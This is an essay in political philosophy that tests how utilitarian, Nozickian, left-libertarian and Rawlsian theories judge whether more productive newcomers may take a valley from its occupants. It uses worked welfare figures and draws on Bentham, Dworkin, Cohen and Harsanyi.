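Miller's question about pride also poses a problem for the occupants. If the newcomers should get over their wish to civilize the valley, perhaps the occupants should get over their attachment to it. An impartial judge can't discount one side's feelings and count the other's without some test of which feelings matter. He can't use rightful ownership as the test, because that is what he is trying to decide.

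### Welfare in the valley

The valley example shows how much depends on these feelings. Suppose that each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of his grain for the year. Doubling someone's grain adds 0.69 to his welfare whether he starts with 20 measures or 200, so a measure does more good to a poor person than to a rich one. Let L be the further welfare that each occupant loses every year if the newcomers remove him, because he has lost his home and the life he had there and is angry about it. The calculation assumes that the same amount of grain gives everyone the same welfare, so it excludes the "utility monsters" and super-beneficiaries of later philosophy, who get far more from the same resources.

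| Change in yearly welfare, compared with leaving the occupants alone | Each occupant | Each newcomer | All 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid expulsion | −1.61 − L | +1.42 | 4,059 − 1,000 L |
| Paid expulsion | +0.69 − L | +1.25 | 5,704 − 1,000 L |
| Sharing | +0.69 | +0.74 | 3,649 |

Unpaid expulsion yields the most grain but always does less good than paid expulsion, because the payment is worth far more to the occupants than to the newcomers. Paid expulsion does more good than sharing only if L is below about 2.06. A loss of that size is as bad as falling from 200 measures a year to 26. Someone who thinks losing one's country is worse than this will prefer sharing, while someone who thinks people mostly recover will prefer paid expulsion.

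If the valley can't be shared, the choice is between paid expulsion and leaving the occupants alone, and a utilitarian would choose expulsion unless L is above 5.70. A loss that large is as bad as falling from 200 measures to two-thirds of one measure, which nobody could live on. So a utilitarian who rules out sharing has all but accepted expulsion, and an actual colonizer would have good reason to claim that sharing is impossible.

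The half-and-half division is arbitrary too. Suppose the newcomers farm nine-tenths of the valley, the occupants stay on the rest, and everyone gets an equal share of all the grain. Each person then has 246 measures, against 264 if the newcomers expelled the occupants and divided the grain equally. Expulsion then does more good only if L is below 0.35. But the occupants have refused to leave for twice their present grain, which suggests, if they know their own interests, that L is above 0.69. So this kind of sharing does more good than expulsion, provided the occupants don't much mind living on a tenth of their land among four times as many strangers. They may well mind, since Sidgwick himself expected settlers to absorb the natives as well as their territory. A utilitarian has to estimate how much worse removal would be than life as a minority.

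The calculation also raises a difficulty about Sidgwick's demand for full compensation. To make up for L in grain, the newcomers would have to pay each occupant 272 measures if L is 1, and 448 if it is 1.5. They can afford this as long as L is below 2.30. But the payment that maximizes total welfare is 264 measures, which gives everybody the same amount. It stays at 264 however large L is, because by assumption a grieving man gets no more good from an extra measure than a contented one. So once L is above 0.97, maximizing total happiness requires less than full compensation. Sidgwick wants both, so he needs a further reason for full compensation.

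### Security of expectation

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, supplies one in *Principles of the Civil Code*. He divides the evils of an attack on property into four. The owner goes without the thing, and suffers the pain of losing something he had built his plans on. Other owners then begin to fear for what they have, and finally people stop working for a future they can't count on. The calculation above includes only the effects on people in the valley, but the last two evils spread well beyond it.

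Bentham traces these evils to expectation, which he calls "a chain which unites our present and our future existence". People can plan only if the law protects the hopes it has raised, and he counts the pain people feel when those hopes are disappointed as a distinct evil. The wider effects could easily decide the case. If L is 1, paid expulsion beats sharing by 1,055. But if ten thousand farmers in nearby valleys hear about the expulsion, become afraid to invest in their fields, and harvest a tenth less, their total welfare falls by about 1,054, which cancels almost all of the advantage.

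Bentham concludes that a legislator should maintain whatever distribution of property already exists, even though different distributions "do not produce the same amount of happiness". This protects the occupants, but he says that security also requires preserving arrangements such as Russia's, where by his own account the cultivator is a slave. Few utilitarians today would accept that, and once they allow that some holdings are bad enough to disturb, they have to explain why a tenfold loss of harvest is not reason enough to disturb one.

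Bentham's other arguments fit the valley less well. He says that when a government abolishes a useless post without compensating the man who held it, the profit is divided among so many people that none of them notices it, while one man feels the whole loss. The newcomers would notice their gain, since paid expulsion gives each of them three and a half times as much grain. Bentham also argues that if it is right to sacrifice one person's fortune to increase the fortunes of others, there is always the same reason to sacrifice one more. But a utilitarian should stop when the next sacrifice would do more harm than good. Bentham adds that either the first person's interest is sacred or nobody's is, but here he seems to be appealing to a kind of right that the rest of his theory excludes.

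Bentham is more persuasive when he argues from habit. The Romans founded colonies by stripping the lawful owners in conquered countries, and Bentham thinks this taught them to disregard property generally, until they were confiscating from one another. He praises William Penn's settlers in America as "true conquerors" because they used no force. But he also describes the interior of America as a solitude crossed by "barbarous hordes", and holds that people have only a feeble kind of property before there are laws. On this view, the peoples whom settlers were most likely to displace had the weakest expectations of keeping their land. The occupants of the valley, as settled farmers, would have stronger ones.

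Newcomers might avoid most of the disappointment by waiting. Bentham advises a legislator who wants a law that goes against people's expectations to make it take effect at a distant date, so that the young can grow up prepared for it. He thinks monasteries should have closed this way, by taking no new members. The newcomers could therefore announce that the valley will be theirs in sixty years. Bentham says that expectation extends to the generations that follow us, so the announcement would still hurt parents who had hoped to leave their fields to their children, but much less than an eviction would.

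Time strengthens the newcomers' case in another way, because the pain of removal may fade while the larger harvest continues. If the pain lasts for thirty years and the harvest for a hundred, L would have to average more than 6.85 over those thirty years for sharing to do more good. Bentham would reject this reasoning, because he thinks it absurd to "torment the living" for the happiness of people who may never be born. Many later utilitarians count future people equally, and for them almost any temporary loss will eventually be worth it.

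### A public rule for reliable takers

The idealized appropriator escapes Hume's objections about execution and some of Bentham's. Bentham, writing about judges who put their own will in place of the legislator's, warns that we should dread any power above the law, even one whose immediate effects are useful, because the good it can do is narrowly limited and the evil is not. If everyone knows that the taker is reliable, the evil is limited too.

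But much of the fear Bentham describes would remain even if nobody made a mistake. Farmers fear losing their land, and a perfectly reliable appropriator will take it whenever the conditions hold. People with much more skilful neighbours might be more alarmed by an honest, well-enforced rule of this kind than by a corrupt one that nobody applied.

Rule utilitarians make such effects central. They judge an act by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, rather than by the act's own results. The philosopher Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), holds that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would do most for well-being, with some extra weight for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalized it. The burdens of getting people to internalize the code count against it.

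A public rule might let a newcomer take land if he pays the holders and a trustworthy body has certified that he is impartial and far more productive. Farmers would then have a reason to become more productive, which counts in favour of the rule. But they would also have a reason to hide how good their land is, or to exhaust the soil before somebody better arrives. The newcomers would not be safe either, because still better farmers could later take the land from them. Bentham asks those who want to equalize property how they can avoid redistributing it again after doing so once. Each round would add another L, and each set of holders would invest less in the land because they expected the next round.

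These costs would largely disappear if the takers always compensated the holders in full, since nobody fears an exchange that leaves him no worse off. But someone has to find out what full compensation is, usually by asking the holders what they would accept, and a rule that requires asking them comes close to requiring their consent. This may be the best utilitarian argument for letting occupants refuse. It still depends on the taker not knowing L, and the idealized appropriator makes no factual errors, so he would know L without asking.

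A rule utilitarian could say that ordinary people need simple rules against taking land, and that exceptions are too hard to teach. That is plausible for a rule everyone has to apply, but less so for an exception limited to a few takers whom everyone can recognize, who pay in full, and who take land only where sharing is impossible. If such an exception did more good than harm, the best code would contain it. The indirect reply therefore gives the occupants a lot of protection, even against some perfectly fair takers, but not a right to stay whatever the results.

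### Wealth in place of welfare

Nobody can observe L directly, and the American judge Richard Posner proposed that courts should aim at wealth instead. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin set out the theory in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) in order to reject it. Social wealth is greatest when every resource is with the person who values it most, and someone values a thing more only if he is both willing and able to pay more for it. If a confectioner would lose $10 by stopping a noisy machine, and the doctor next door would lose $9 if it ran, the right to decide is worth more to the confectioner. If bargaining costs little, he will get the right whatever the court decides, because he can buy it. If bargaining would cost more than the $1 difference, then under this theory the court should give him the right without his paying the doctor anything.

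Dworkin then imagines that Derek owns a book he would sell for $2, and that Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek without compensation and gives it to Amartya, which costs less than the two of them would have spent on bargaining. Social wealth has risen. Dworkin asks whether there has been any gain at all, rather than whether the injustice outweighs the gain, and he thinks most people will agree with him that the new situation is no better in any respect.

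A defender of Posner can say that the law would increase wealth more by forbidding theft and making Amartya buy the book. Dworkin answers that the theory recommends sales only because an agreed price is evidence that each party prefers what he gets to what he gives up. The tyrant already knows both prices, so he would learn nothing from a sale. Likewise, the idealized appropriator already has all the information that bargaining would have produced.

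In *The Value of Wealth*, a reply to Dworkin and Anthony Kronman, Posner (1980) continued to defend wealth maximization as an ethical guide to policy, especially in judge-made law. Dworkin allows for less ambitious defenses, in which wealth might be useful as a cause of other good things or as a stand-in for something courts can't pursue directly, such as happiness. In the valley it is a poor stand-in, because if we count grain as wealth, unpaid expulsion ranks first even though it leaves the occupants poorest.

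Under the theory, who values the valley most can also depend on who holds it to start with. Dworkin points out that people often ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. If he won the right to buy Wimbledon tickets for £5, he would not sell them for £50, but if he lost he would not pay even £20. He suggests that a transfer should count as increasing wealth only if the recipient would end up with the thing whichever party held it first, and that otherwise the theory gives no answer. If the occupants were outside the valley and had to bid for it, the newcomers would easily outbid them. As its holders, the occupants might refuse even 1,000 measures each, which is the most the newcomers could pay without ending up worse off than they began.

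Utilitarians can agree with Dworkin about the book, since Amartya may be willing to pay a dollar more only because he is richer. To test their view, we have to change the case so that Amartya would enjoy the book much more than Derek does. The tyrant then produces more of something that matters, and it is harder to deny that the new situation is better in some respect. Many people will still think the tyrant should have left the book alone.

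### Who bears the loss

They object that the sum of welfare ignores who bears the loss. Suppose L is 1.5, so that paid expulsion does more good than sharing, by 4,204 to 3,649. An occupant would have as much grain after paid expulsion as under sharing, but his grief at being expelled would leave him as badly off as someone with 45 measures and no such grief, and only the newcomers would gain. One person can reasonably accept a loss now for a greater gain later because he will enjoy that gain himself, but the occupants will not enjoy the newcomers' grain.

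A utilitarian will reply that the sum includes the occupants' losses at full weight, and that every option leaves somebody worse off than he might have been. If nobody disturbs the occupants, each newcomer has 80 measures a year when he could have had 280, and there are four newcomers for every occupant. Counting only what the occupants would give up as a loss treats the present holdings as the natural starting point, and the utilitarian will ask why boundaries that nobody chose fairly should have that status.

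A utilitarian can also give more weight to the people who end up worst off. When L is 1.5, sharing is better if we count a loss to an occupant 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain to a newcomer. Many people would accept that weighting. Expulsion would then need a larger harvest to justify it, but the harvest could be that large.

A utilitarian can't accept as it stands the occupants' argument that the newcomers lose nothing when they fail to get a valley that was never theirs. The argument depends on the occupants' title having moral weight before anyone has added up the consequences.

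## Rights as side constraints since 1974

Robert Nozick gives title that kind of weight in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treats rights as side constraints on action, not as goals to promote, and the two views can require different actions even from people who care only about rights. Suppose a mob will burn and kill in a town unless someone is punished for a crime that enraged it, and the authorities can calm it by punishing a man they know to be innocent. If they aim to minimize serious rights violations, they should punish him. Nozick calls this position a "utilitarianism of rights" because it aims to minimize rights violations as a utilitarian would minimize unhappiness. On Nozick's own view, the man's right rules out punishing him, however many violations by other people that would prevent.

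In the valley case, suppose a third people is about to expel the inhabitants of three other valleys, and will drop the plan if the newcomers take this one. Anyone who wants to minimize expulsions must help the newcomers take it. Under a side constraint against expulsion, the newcomers may not take the valley, even though three expulsions will follow instead of one.

Nozick admits that side constraints can look irrational, since anyone who cares so much about rights violations would seem to have reason to aim for the fewest. He answers that people are separate, and no larger being both suffers the occupants' loss and enjoys the newcomers' harvest. He thus turns the complaint about who bears the loss into a ground for side constraints. A utilitarian who gives extra weight to the worst off still adds up gains and losses across different lives, and Nozick thinks no such sum can justify sacrificing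 anyone.

Utilitarians replied that the newcomers also lose if nobody disturbs the occupants. Nozick answers by distinguishing between forcing someone to contribute to another person's welfare, which violates his rights, and not providing someone with what he needs, which does not. He claims only that this position is consistent, and says that consistency does not make it acceptable.

The newcomers would also not obviously be using the occupants, since they want the land and would prefer that nobody lived on it. But Nozick's principle forbids sacrificing people as well as using them. According to the introduction to his thought by Essential Scholars (2022), he thinks the constraints protect a person's capacity to form a plan for his life and act on it. Taking farmers' land would interfere with this capacity, because most farmers' plans involve their farms.

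This argument does not rule out every paid expulsion. Doubling an occupant's grain adds 0.69 to his welfare on the logarithmic scale used earlier. If leaving home lowers it by only 0.5, he ends up better off, and nobody has sacrificed him to anyone. Nozick says that the separateness of persons forbids harming one person to benefit another, but that a ban on forcing people for their own good needs a further premise, that each person has his own life *to lead*. The objection to taking the boy's big tunic also depends on this premise.

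With that premise added, if the occupants own the valley, neither the newcomers' higher yield nor their fairness justifies taking it without the occupants' consent. Kant reached a similar conclusion, but he thought title remained provisional until there was a common legislature. For Nozick, title can be conclusive without one, and it holds against majorities as well as strangers.

### Taking and paying

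In chapter 4 Nozick asks why anyone should forbid a boundary crossing, an act that infringes someone's right, if the victim gets full compensation. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off, by his own preferences, than he would have been without the act. Paid expulsion may not meet this standard, since the occupants have refused an offer of 200 measures.

One of Nozick's answers is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. If a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises him $2,000 if it happens, he will spend the month afraid. Nobody will compensate all the people who worry but whose arms are never broken. Bentham had already counted this kind of alarm as a harm. Nozick adds that people would feel it even if payment were guaranteed, because they fear the bad part of a package even when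 they would welcome the package as a whole.

Nozick acknowledges that his argument from fear has limits. Most people would not be frightened to hear that someone might borrow their car next month and compensate them fully. If people who grew up among random assaults learned to shrug them off, he says, fear would not be a very deep reason for forbidding them. He also considers a taker who compensates everyone his announcement frightens, and objects mainly that almost nobody could afford it. The newcomers, however, could pay ten thousand nervous neighbours 10 measures each with a ninth of the 900,000 measures that expulsion adds to the total harvest. Some people would still worry about announcements they had not heard, but Nozick concedes that such fears may be too slight to justify a prohibition.

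The other answer concerns the gains from exchange. Suppose for the moment that the occupants care only about grain. Full compensation is then 100 measures each, what they have now. The newcomers would keep the whole surplus of 900,000 and have 305 each. In an agreed sale, the price could have been anything from 100 measures per occupant, the least the occupants would accept, to 1,000, the most the newcomers could pay without loss. At 550, halfway between, they would split the surplus equally, and each newcomer would still have 192.5. A rule that allows crossings with full compensation therefore works like a law requiring every sale to take place at the price most favourable to the buyer. Nozick says that nobody has given a reason for dividing the gains in this way.

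Under paid expulsion, the occupants' 200 measures give them a ninth of the surplus, so they may have either of two reasons to refuse. Perhaps 200 falls far short of making up for losing their home, or perhaps they would sell at 550 and think 200 a poor offer. Sidgwick's impartial settler, who compares the occupants' loss with the payment, would miss the second possibility.

Nozick calls the price a sale would have fetched market compensation, and says the best way to find it is to let people negotiate. Dworkin's tyrant did not need a negotiation, but an appropriator who makes no factual errors might still need one to set this price. The price depends on how two parties would bargain within a very wide range, and there may be no fact about where they would settle. If there is such a fact and he pays accordingly, he has met the argument about dividing the gains. Nozick could still object that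 such a system uses people as means and leaves their plans open to arbitrary interference, which brings back the argument about separate lives.

Some occupants might refuse any price. No payment would then fully compensate them, so even the permissive rule would forbid the newcomers to take the valley. This holds only if the occupants' own preferences, rather than someone else's valuation, determine what counts as full compensation.

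Calabresi and Melamed (1972) had drawn the same distinction in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, two years before Nozick's book. A property rule protects something when anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the holder agrees to, so the holder has a veto. A liability rule protects it when anyone may take it by paying an objectively determined value, even if the holder would have asked for more. The same house can be protected by a property rule against a neighbour who wants to buy it and by a liability rule against a government that takes it by eminent domain, as the city did in *Kelo*. In these terms, Nozick protects the valley with a property rule, and paid expulsion treats it as if only a liability rule protected it.

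Legal economists usually recommend liability rules where bargaining is too expensive. According to *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986), such a rule duplicates the result of a market by letting the people who value a thing most compel its transfer and pay damages. The same people end up with the thing, but the gains may be divided quite differently. Even Nozick permits some boundary crossings with compensation when getting prior consent would be impossible or extremely costly, for example because the victim is in a monastery under a vow of silence. But the obstacle must be something other than the victim's refusal, so this exception does not cover the newcomers, who know who the occupants are, asked them and were refused.

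Calabresi and Melamed also assume a state, which decides who is entitled to what and, under a liability rule, sets the price. Without such decisions, they say, whoever is stronger or shrewder will win. In the valley, the newcomers would both buy the land and set its price. Because they are impartial, they may set it well, but nobody would have authorized them to act as a court.

### What title the occupants have

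This protection depends on the occupants owning the valley. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, explains why that is harder to establish than their ownership of themselves. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, says that reading Nozick disturbed his dogmatic socialist convictions. He noticed that people on the left, who call having good eyes mere luck, lose confidence when he asks whether the state may run a lottery that makes the losers give an eye to the blind. It is plausible that a person may decide what happens to his eye simply because it is his, but nobody has a comparable tie to a piece of the outside world without an argument for it. Cohen thinks that Nozick gives the ownership of land a moral quality that more plausibly belongs to self-ownership.

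Nozick's account of how land becomes property is sketchy. He asks whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars owns the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. If labour gives title by improving things, he doubts that the title should cover the whole thing rather than only the added value. But he insists on a version of the Lockean proviso, under which nobody gains a permanent, bequeathable right to an unowned thing if this worsens the position of others who can no longer use it, unless the appropriator compensates them.

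Nozick says an appropriation can cost people either the chance to appropriate something themselves or the free use of what they used before. He thinks that counting the first kind of loss might undo all property. The last person to appropriate land leaves somebody with none to appropriate, so his taking would be illegitimate. The person before him would then have ended legitimate appropriation, so that taking would be illegitimate too, and so on back to the first. Nozick therefore counts only the loss of free use, and allows other benefits to offset it.

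The newcomers could appeal to this proviso. Suppose that, had nobody ever fenced the valley, each of them could have gathered 5 measures a year there. Their total loss is 20,000 measures a year, and unless trade with the valley has compensated them, the occupants owe them 20 of the 100 measures each occupant grows. That would be a real burden, but it gives the newcomers no right to the land. Their skill at farming doesn't increase what they are owed, because the comparison is with an unfenced valley, not one they had farmed. Colonizers found Locke's low estimate of what wild land yields very useful, but here it reduces what the newcomers can claim.

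Suppose instead that the occupants herd animals over the valley and live as well as they would on 100 measures of grain each, but nobody owns the land. The newcomers may then fence all of it, as long as the herders end up no worse off than if it had stayed open. If the herders care only about their standard of living, 100 measures each is enough, and 200 is more than required. So Nozick forbids expelling owners even with payment, but permits it when the occupants only use the land. Because the herders have no veto, they can't bargain for any of the surplus, whereas owners could hold out for nearly all of it.

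It also matters whether the land is owned individually or collectively. If each occupant owns his own field, the newcomers can buy from anyone willing to sell, and a farmer who refuses may end up living among strangers with no grounds to complain of injustice. If the people own the valley together, their collective refusal binds even members who would like to sell. Nozick says that believers in collective property have to explain how the people living in an area get rights over it that people elsewhere lack. Many peoples dispossessed by colonizers held land in common, so Nozick's theory protects them only if someone can supply that explanation.

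### Cohen's two farmers

Cohen mainly objects that the proviso is too easy for the first taker to satisfy. He imagines a world with two people, A and B, who both live off common land. A gets m bushels a year and B gets n. Then A takes so much of the land that B can't live on the rest, and offers B a wage of n + p to work for him, where p is zero or more. B has to accept. Because A is a good organizer, total output rises and A gets m + q, where q is larger than p. Cohen uses only letters. In the figures below, m and n are 100, p is 10 and q is 60.

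| Situation | A has | B has |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the land in common | m = 100 | n = 100 |
| A takes the land | m + q = 160 | n + p = 110 |
| B takes it, and is as able as A | m + p = 110 | n + q = 160 |
| B takes it, and is abler than A | m + q + r = 170 | n + p + s = 180 |
| B takes it, and is less able than A | m = 100 | n = 100 |

A's taking satisfies Nozick's proviso because B has 110 bushels, and would have had 100 if the land had stayed common. But if B is as able as A, he could have had 160 by taking the land first. Cohen asks why B should have to accept "first come, first served" when he may have held back only out of regard for A. If B is abler, both are worse off than if B had taken the land, yet Nozick's rule still lets A keep him out. B might even design the new division of labour himself, for the same wage of 110, while A does nothing except fence the land. In a passage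 that Mises Wire quotes, Cohen's student Michael Otsuka says that one person could, under the proviso, take all the land there is if he hired everyone else at a wage that left them no worse off.

B also loses control over his working life, since he now takes orders from A. Cohen finds it extraordinary that self-described libertarians neglect this loss, though he then sets it aside and argues only in terms of bushels. The valley's occupants would lose something similar under paid expulsion, even if nobody gave them orders, because they would stop farming and live on what another people sent them.

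Nozick's treatment of exchange makes Cohen's objection more awkward for him. He rejected compensated crossings because they give the crosser all the gains. If p is zero, A's appropriation gives A all the gains, and the proviso allows it. Nozick can reply that A infringed no right of B's, since nobody owned the land. Cohen says Nozick needs to argue that the land was unowned and does not. If A and B had owned the land jointly from the start, B could have refused, even if he was the less able organizer, and bargained for a larger share. The proviso makes sense only if the world began as unowned and open to whoever came first.

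This objection helps the occupants less than it may seem to, because in the valley they are the first takers. The newcomers are in the position of the abler B, and if the occupants lost little by leaving home, both peoples would do better with the newcomers in charge. The newcomers would make much the same complaint as Cohen, that Nozick lets A keep the land in such a case. But Cohen does not conclude that B may take it. Joint ownership would bind B too, so neither people could rearrange the valley without the other's consent. If a majority vote of all the joint owners were enough, the newcomers could win it, since they are four-fifths of the population. Cohen has his own doubts about joint ownership, because people who need everyone's permission to use any part of the world hardly own themselves in any useful sense.

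Cohen does not offer a better proviso either. He argues that if an appropriation is compared with every reasonable alternative, somebody would always have been better off under one of them, so almost certainly no economic system will pass. He concludes that we should give up testing systems in this way. The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack has proposed a "self-ownership proviso", which restricts owners whose holdings would disable others from using their own powers. Palomino Flores (2020) argues that this proviso does not overcome Cohen's criticisms, because a system of collective property could also satisfy it.

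### Equal shares and rent

Left-libertarians accept that people own themselves but hold that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. Cohen lists Henry George and Hillel Steiner among those who hold this kind of view. In a joint article, Peter Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka describe several forms the equal claim might take. One lets people use resources freely but not appropriate them, and another requires collective approval. A third lets anyone appropriate unowned resources if he pays the other members of society their per capita share of the full competitive value of what he claims. In effect, people who hold more than an equal share owe rent to people who hold less.

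The valley's occupants would owe more rent than they could pay. Suppose the bare land of the valley would fetch 500,000 measures a year on an open market, and the newcomers' land elsewhere 100,000. Each of the 5,000 people is then entitled to land or rent worth 120. The occupants together are entitled to 120,000 and hold 500,000, so they owe the newcomers 380,000 a year, nearly four times their whole harvest. They could instead keep 24 percent of the valley and grow 24 measures each, which is hardly more than unpaid expulsion leaves them. Or they could lease out that land as well, leave, and live on 120 each.

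So this theory forbids the newcomers to expel anybody, but gives them a claim to about three-quarters of the valley or its equivalent in rent. The claim does not rest on better use, since 4,000 bad farmers would be entitled to the same share. But better use still affects the rent, because full competitive value depends on what others would pay for the land. The more the newcomers could grow, the more the occupants owe for staying. Occupants who want to farm as their grandparents did must therefore pay a rent set by bidders who would farm ten times as well.

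Left-libertarians can soften this by excluding the value of the occupants' ditches and buildings, as the example already does. They can also divide opportunities for welfare instead of market value, as Otsuka does in his own work, which would let people keep more land if leaving it would hurt them badly. An impartial divider would then need to know L, the occupants' loss from removal, just as a utilitarian does. Nozick's owners never have to show how much they would suffer, because they may decline to sell.

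### Catastrophe

In a footnote, Nozick says that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints are absolute, or whether people may violate them to avert "catastrophic moral horror". He does hold that the owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked castaway off it, and that the owner of the only water hole left in a desert may not charge what he likes. He says that no disaster overrides the owner's right in these cases, because under the proviso the owner never had a right to do these things. If the newcomers were starving, the occupants' title might not extend to turning them away, but they have 80 measures each and are not in that position.

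Threshold views hold that a right forbids an act until the stakes reach some level, and then gives way. Nozick's stricter view is open to objections about minor infringements as well as high stakes. Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, points out that if every infringement of a property right is gravely wrong, then so are very mildly toxic pollution and the tiny risk that an aeroplane imposes on the people below it. Almost everything people do would be forbidden, and he argues that the most sophisticated libertarian repairs all fail. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) makes the related criticism that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may be a good reason to limit how far we add up welfare across people without being a reason never to do so.

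These criticisms make it hard to think that every right is absolute. But a right to land can give way easily to a passing aeroplane and still rule out expulsion unless the stakes are enormous. The newcomers need to show that their stakes are both enormous and of the right kind.

If the threshold measures harm, meaning how far people fall below what they have or what they need to live, giving up 900,000 measures a year is not a catastrophe. The newcomers would stay at 80 measures, even if the valley could yield a hundred million. Such a threshold forbids paid expulsion however productive the newcomers are. If only the valley's grain could relieve a famine elsewhere, the threshold might permit the newcomers to take some of the land, but the claim would belong to the hungry and would end when they had enough.

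If the threshold also counts forgone gains, paid expulsion becomes permissible at some size of harvest, and the newcomers' productivity matters after all. A defender has to say how large the gain must be and whether it matters how many people share it. The newcomers' total gain from paid expulsion is 800,000 measures, or 200 each for 4,000 people. The total would be the same if 800,000 people gained one measure each, but few would call the lack of one measure a catastrophe for anyone. The defender would also need to explain why a person's separate existence counts against taking his home for 800,000 measures but not for, say, eight million.

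Even then the occupants would be owed something. Nozick remarks that overridden rights leave a trace. If that trace includes a debt, his argument about exchange bears on its size, because payment that merely left the occupants no worse off would again give the whole surplus to the people who took their land.

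## Contractualist answers: Rawls, Gauthier and Scanlon

Nozick insists that the occupants' title has weight independently of the consequences, and utilitarians deny this. Since the valley's occupants have already refused to leave, contractualists ask what they and the newcomers would agree to under certain conditions, or could not reasonably refuse. Philosophers who set the conditions differently reach different verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a Hobbesian tradition, which includes David Gauthier and derives morality from self-interest, from a Kantian one, which includes John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon and requires principles that one can justify to each person.

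### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The economist John Harsanyi modeled impartial choice as a gamble some years before Rawls did. His chooser ranks the arrangements for the valley as if he had an equal chance of being any of the 5,000 people in it. If he is rational, he maximizes his expected welfare, which with equal chances is the average welfare of everyone in the valley. He therefore agrees with the utilitarian as long as the number of people stays the same. He prefers paid expulsion to sharing if L, the yearly welfare an occupant loses through removal itself, is below 2.06.

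He will also take some alarming risks. If welfare is the logarithm of grain and L is zero, unpaid expulsion gives him a one-in-five chance of 20 measures and a four-in-five chance of 330, which he values as much as a certain 188. He values sharing at only 174 and paid expulsion at 262. He therefore prefers paid expulsion, but if nobody were willing to pay, he would rather risk being driven out with almost nothing than share, as long as L was below 0.41.

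The American philosopher John Rawls also places his choosers behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their class, their talents or what they value. But in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) holds that they have no objective grounds for assuming an equal chance of being any given person. Without probabilities, he thinks, they should follow the maximin rule and choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is best. This leads them to the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

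Applied to grain alone, that principle favours the newcomers. The worst-off people have 200 measures each under paid expulsion, 167.5 under sharing, 80 if nothing changes and 20 under unpaid expulsion. They are the occupants under either kind of expulsion and the newcomers otherwise, so an occupant who refuses to move is refusing to help people poorer than himself.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone who followed it would choose a tedious job in New York over an excellent one in Chicago because the flight to Chicago might crash. Rawls never recommended the rule for ordinary life. He thought it suitable where people can't estimate probabilities, can secure a satisfactory minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the alternatives intolerable.

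The disagreement over probabilities hardly matters in the valley as long as only grain counts. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without known probabilities. Two are equal chances and maximin, and the others are Leonard Savage's and Leonid Hurwicz's. Savage's rule minimizes the largest possible regret, so it selects paid expulsion. The largest regret under paid expulsion is 50, for a newcomer who has 280 measures and might have had 330, while under sharing it is 162.5. Hurwicz's rule weighs the best outcome against the worst according to the chooser's optimism. It also selects paid expulsion, unless the chooser gives the best outcome more than 78 percent of the weight, in which case it selects unpaid expulsion.

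The rules can favor different choices once the pain of removal counts. With the payments in the example, an expelled occupant is worse off than a newcomer would be under sharing once L exceeds 0.18, so a chooser who applied maximin to welfare would then prefer sharing. Harsanyi's chooser switches to sharing only at 2.06. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, attributes the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than to a technical dispute about decision theory. On his account, Harsanyi's model expresses an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's expresses autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. The idealized appropriator is impartial by stipulation, but impartiality alone does not determine which model he should use.

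### What Rawls could say for the occupants

Rawls himself would not put L into the calculation. He measures how well off people are by "primary goods", the things anyone needs whatever his plans: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Grief for a lost valley is not a primary good, so the occupants' case has to appeal to one of the goods listed.

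For Rawls, the basic liberties come before the difference principle, so no gain in wealth can justify giving one up. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls 2001) counts the right to hold personal property among them, because people need it for independence and self-respect, but leaves out private ownership of natural resources and of the means of production. A house is presumably personal property, but the valley's fields are both natural resources and means of production. Newcomers could therefore let the occupants keep their houses, take every field, and pay each occupant 200 measures a year without violating this right.

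Freedom of movement and free choice of occupation are also primary goods, and paid expulsion restricts both, since the occupants may no longer live in the valley or farm there. But this helps the occupants only against expulsion, because in a single society the newcomers have the same freedom of movement and could settle in the valley even if the occupants objected.

A deeper argument concerns self-respect, which Rawls calls perhaps the most important primary good. By this he means a person's conviction that his plan of life is worth carrying out and his confidence that he can do it. An expelled farmer loses the work his plan was built on and is told that others do it ten times better. The newcomers were comparing harvests and think no less of the farmers, but Rawls thinks people in a just society get their self-respect mainly from equal citizenship, and the farmers had no part in the decision.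 Giving them a vote would remove that complaint without saving their fields, because the newcomers outnumber them four to one and owning land is not among the liberties that a majority must leave alone.

All this treats the two peoples as one society, which is what Rawls designed the difference principle for. For separate peoples, *The Law of Peoples* (1999) describes a different agreement, made by representatives who each speak for a whole people without knowing its territory's size, its population or its strength. According to Soderberg, in *John Rawls on Just War*, the principles they accept begin with respect for each people's freedom and independence and include a duty not to intervene. Rawls adds that a people cannot make up for neglecting its land or failing to regulate its numbers by conquering another people or migrating into their territory without their consent. So he would condemn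 both kinds of expulsion, and sharing too if the occupants refuse it.

His reason is close to Bentham's. An asset tends to deteriorate unless a particular agent is responsible for it and bears the loss if it does, and a people's territory is such an asset. This explains why every territory should have a settled owner, but not why the owner should be whoever lives there now, since the newcomers would look after the valley too. Rawls grants that boundaries often look arbitrary, but replies that without a world state there must be boundaries of some kind.

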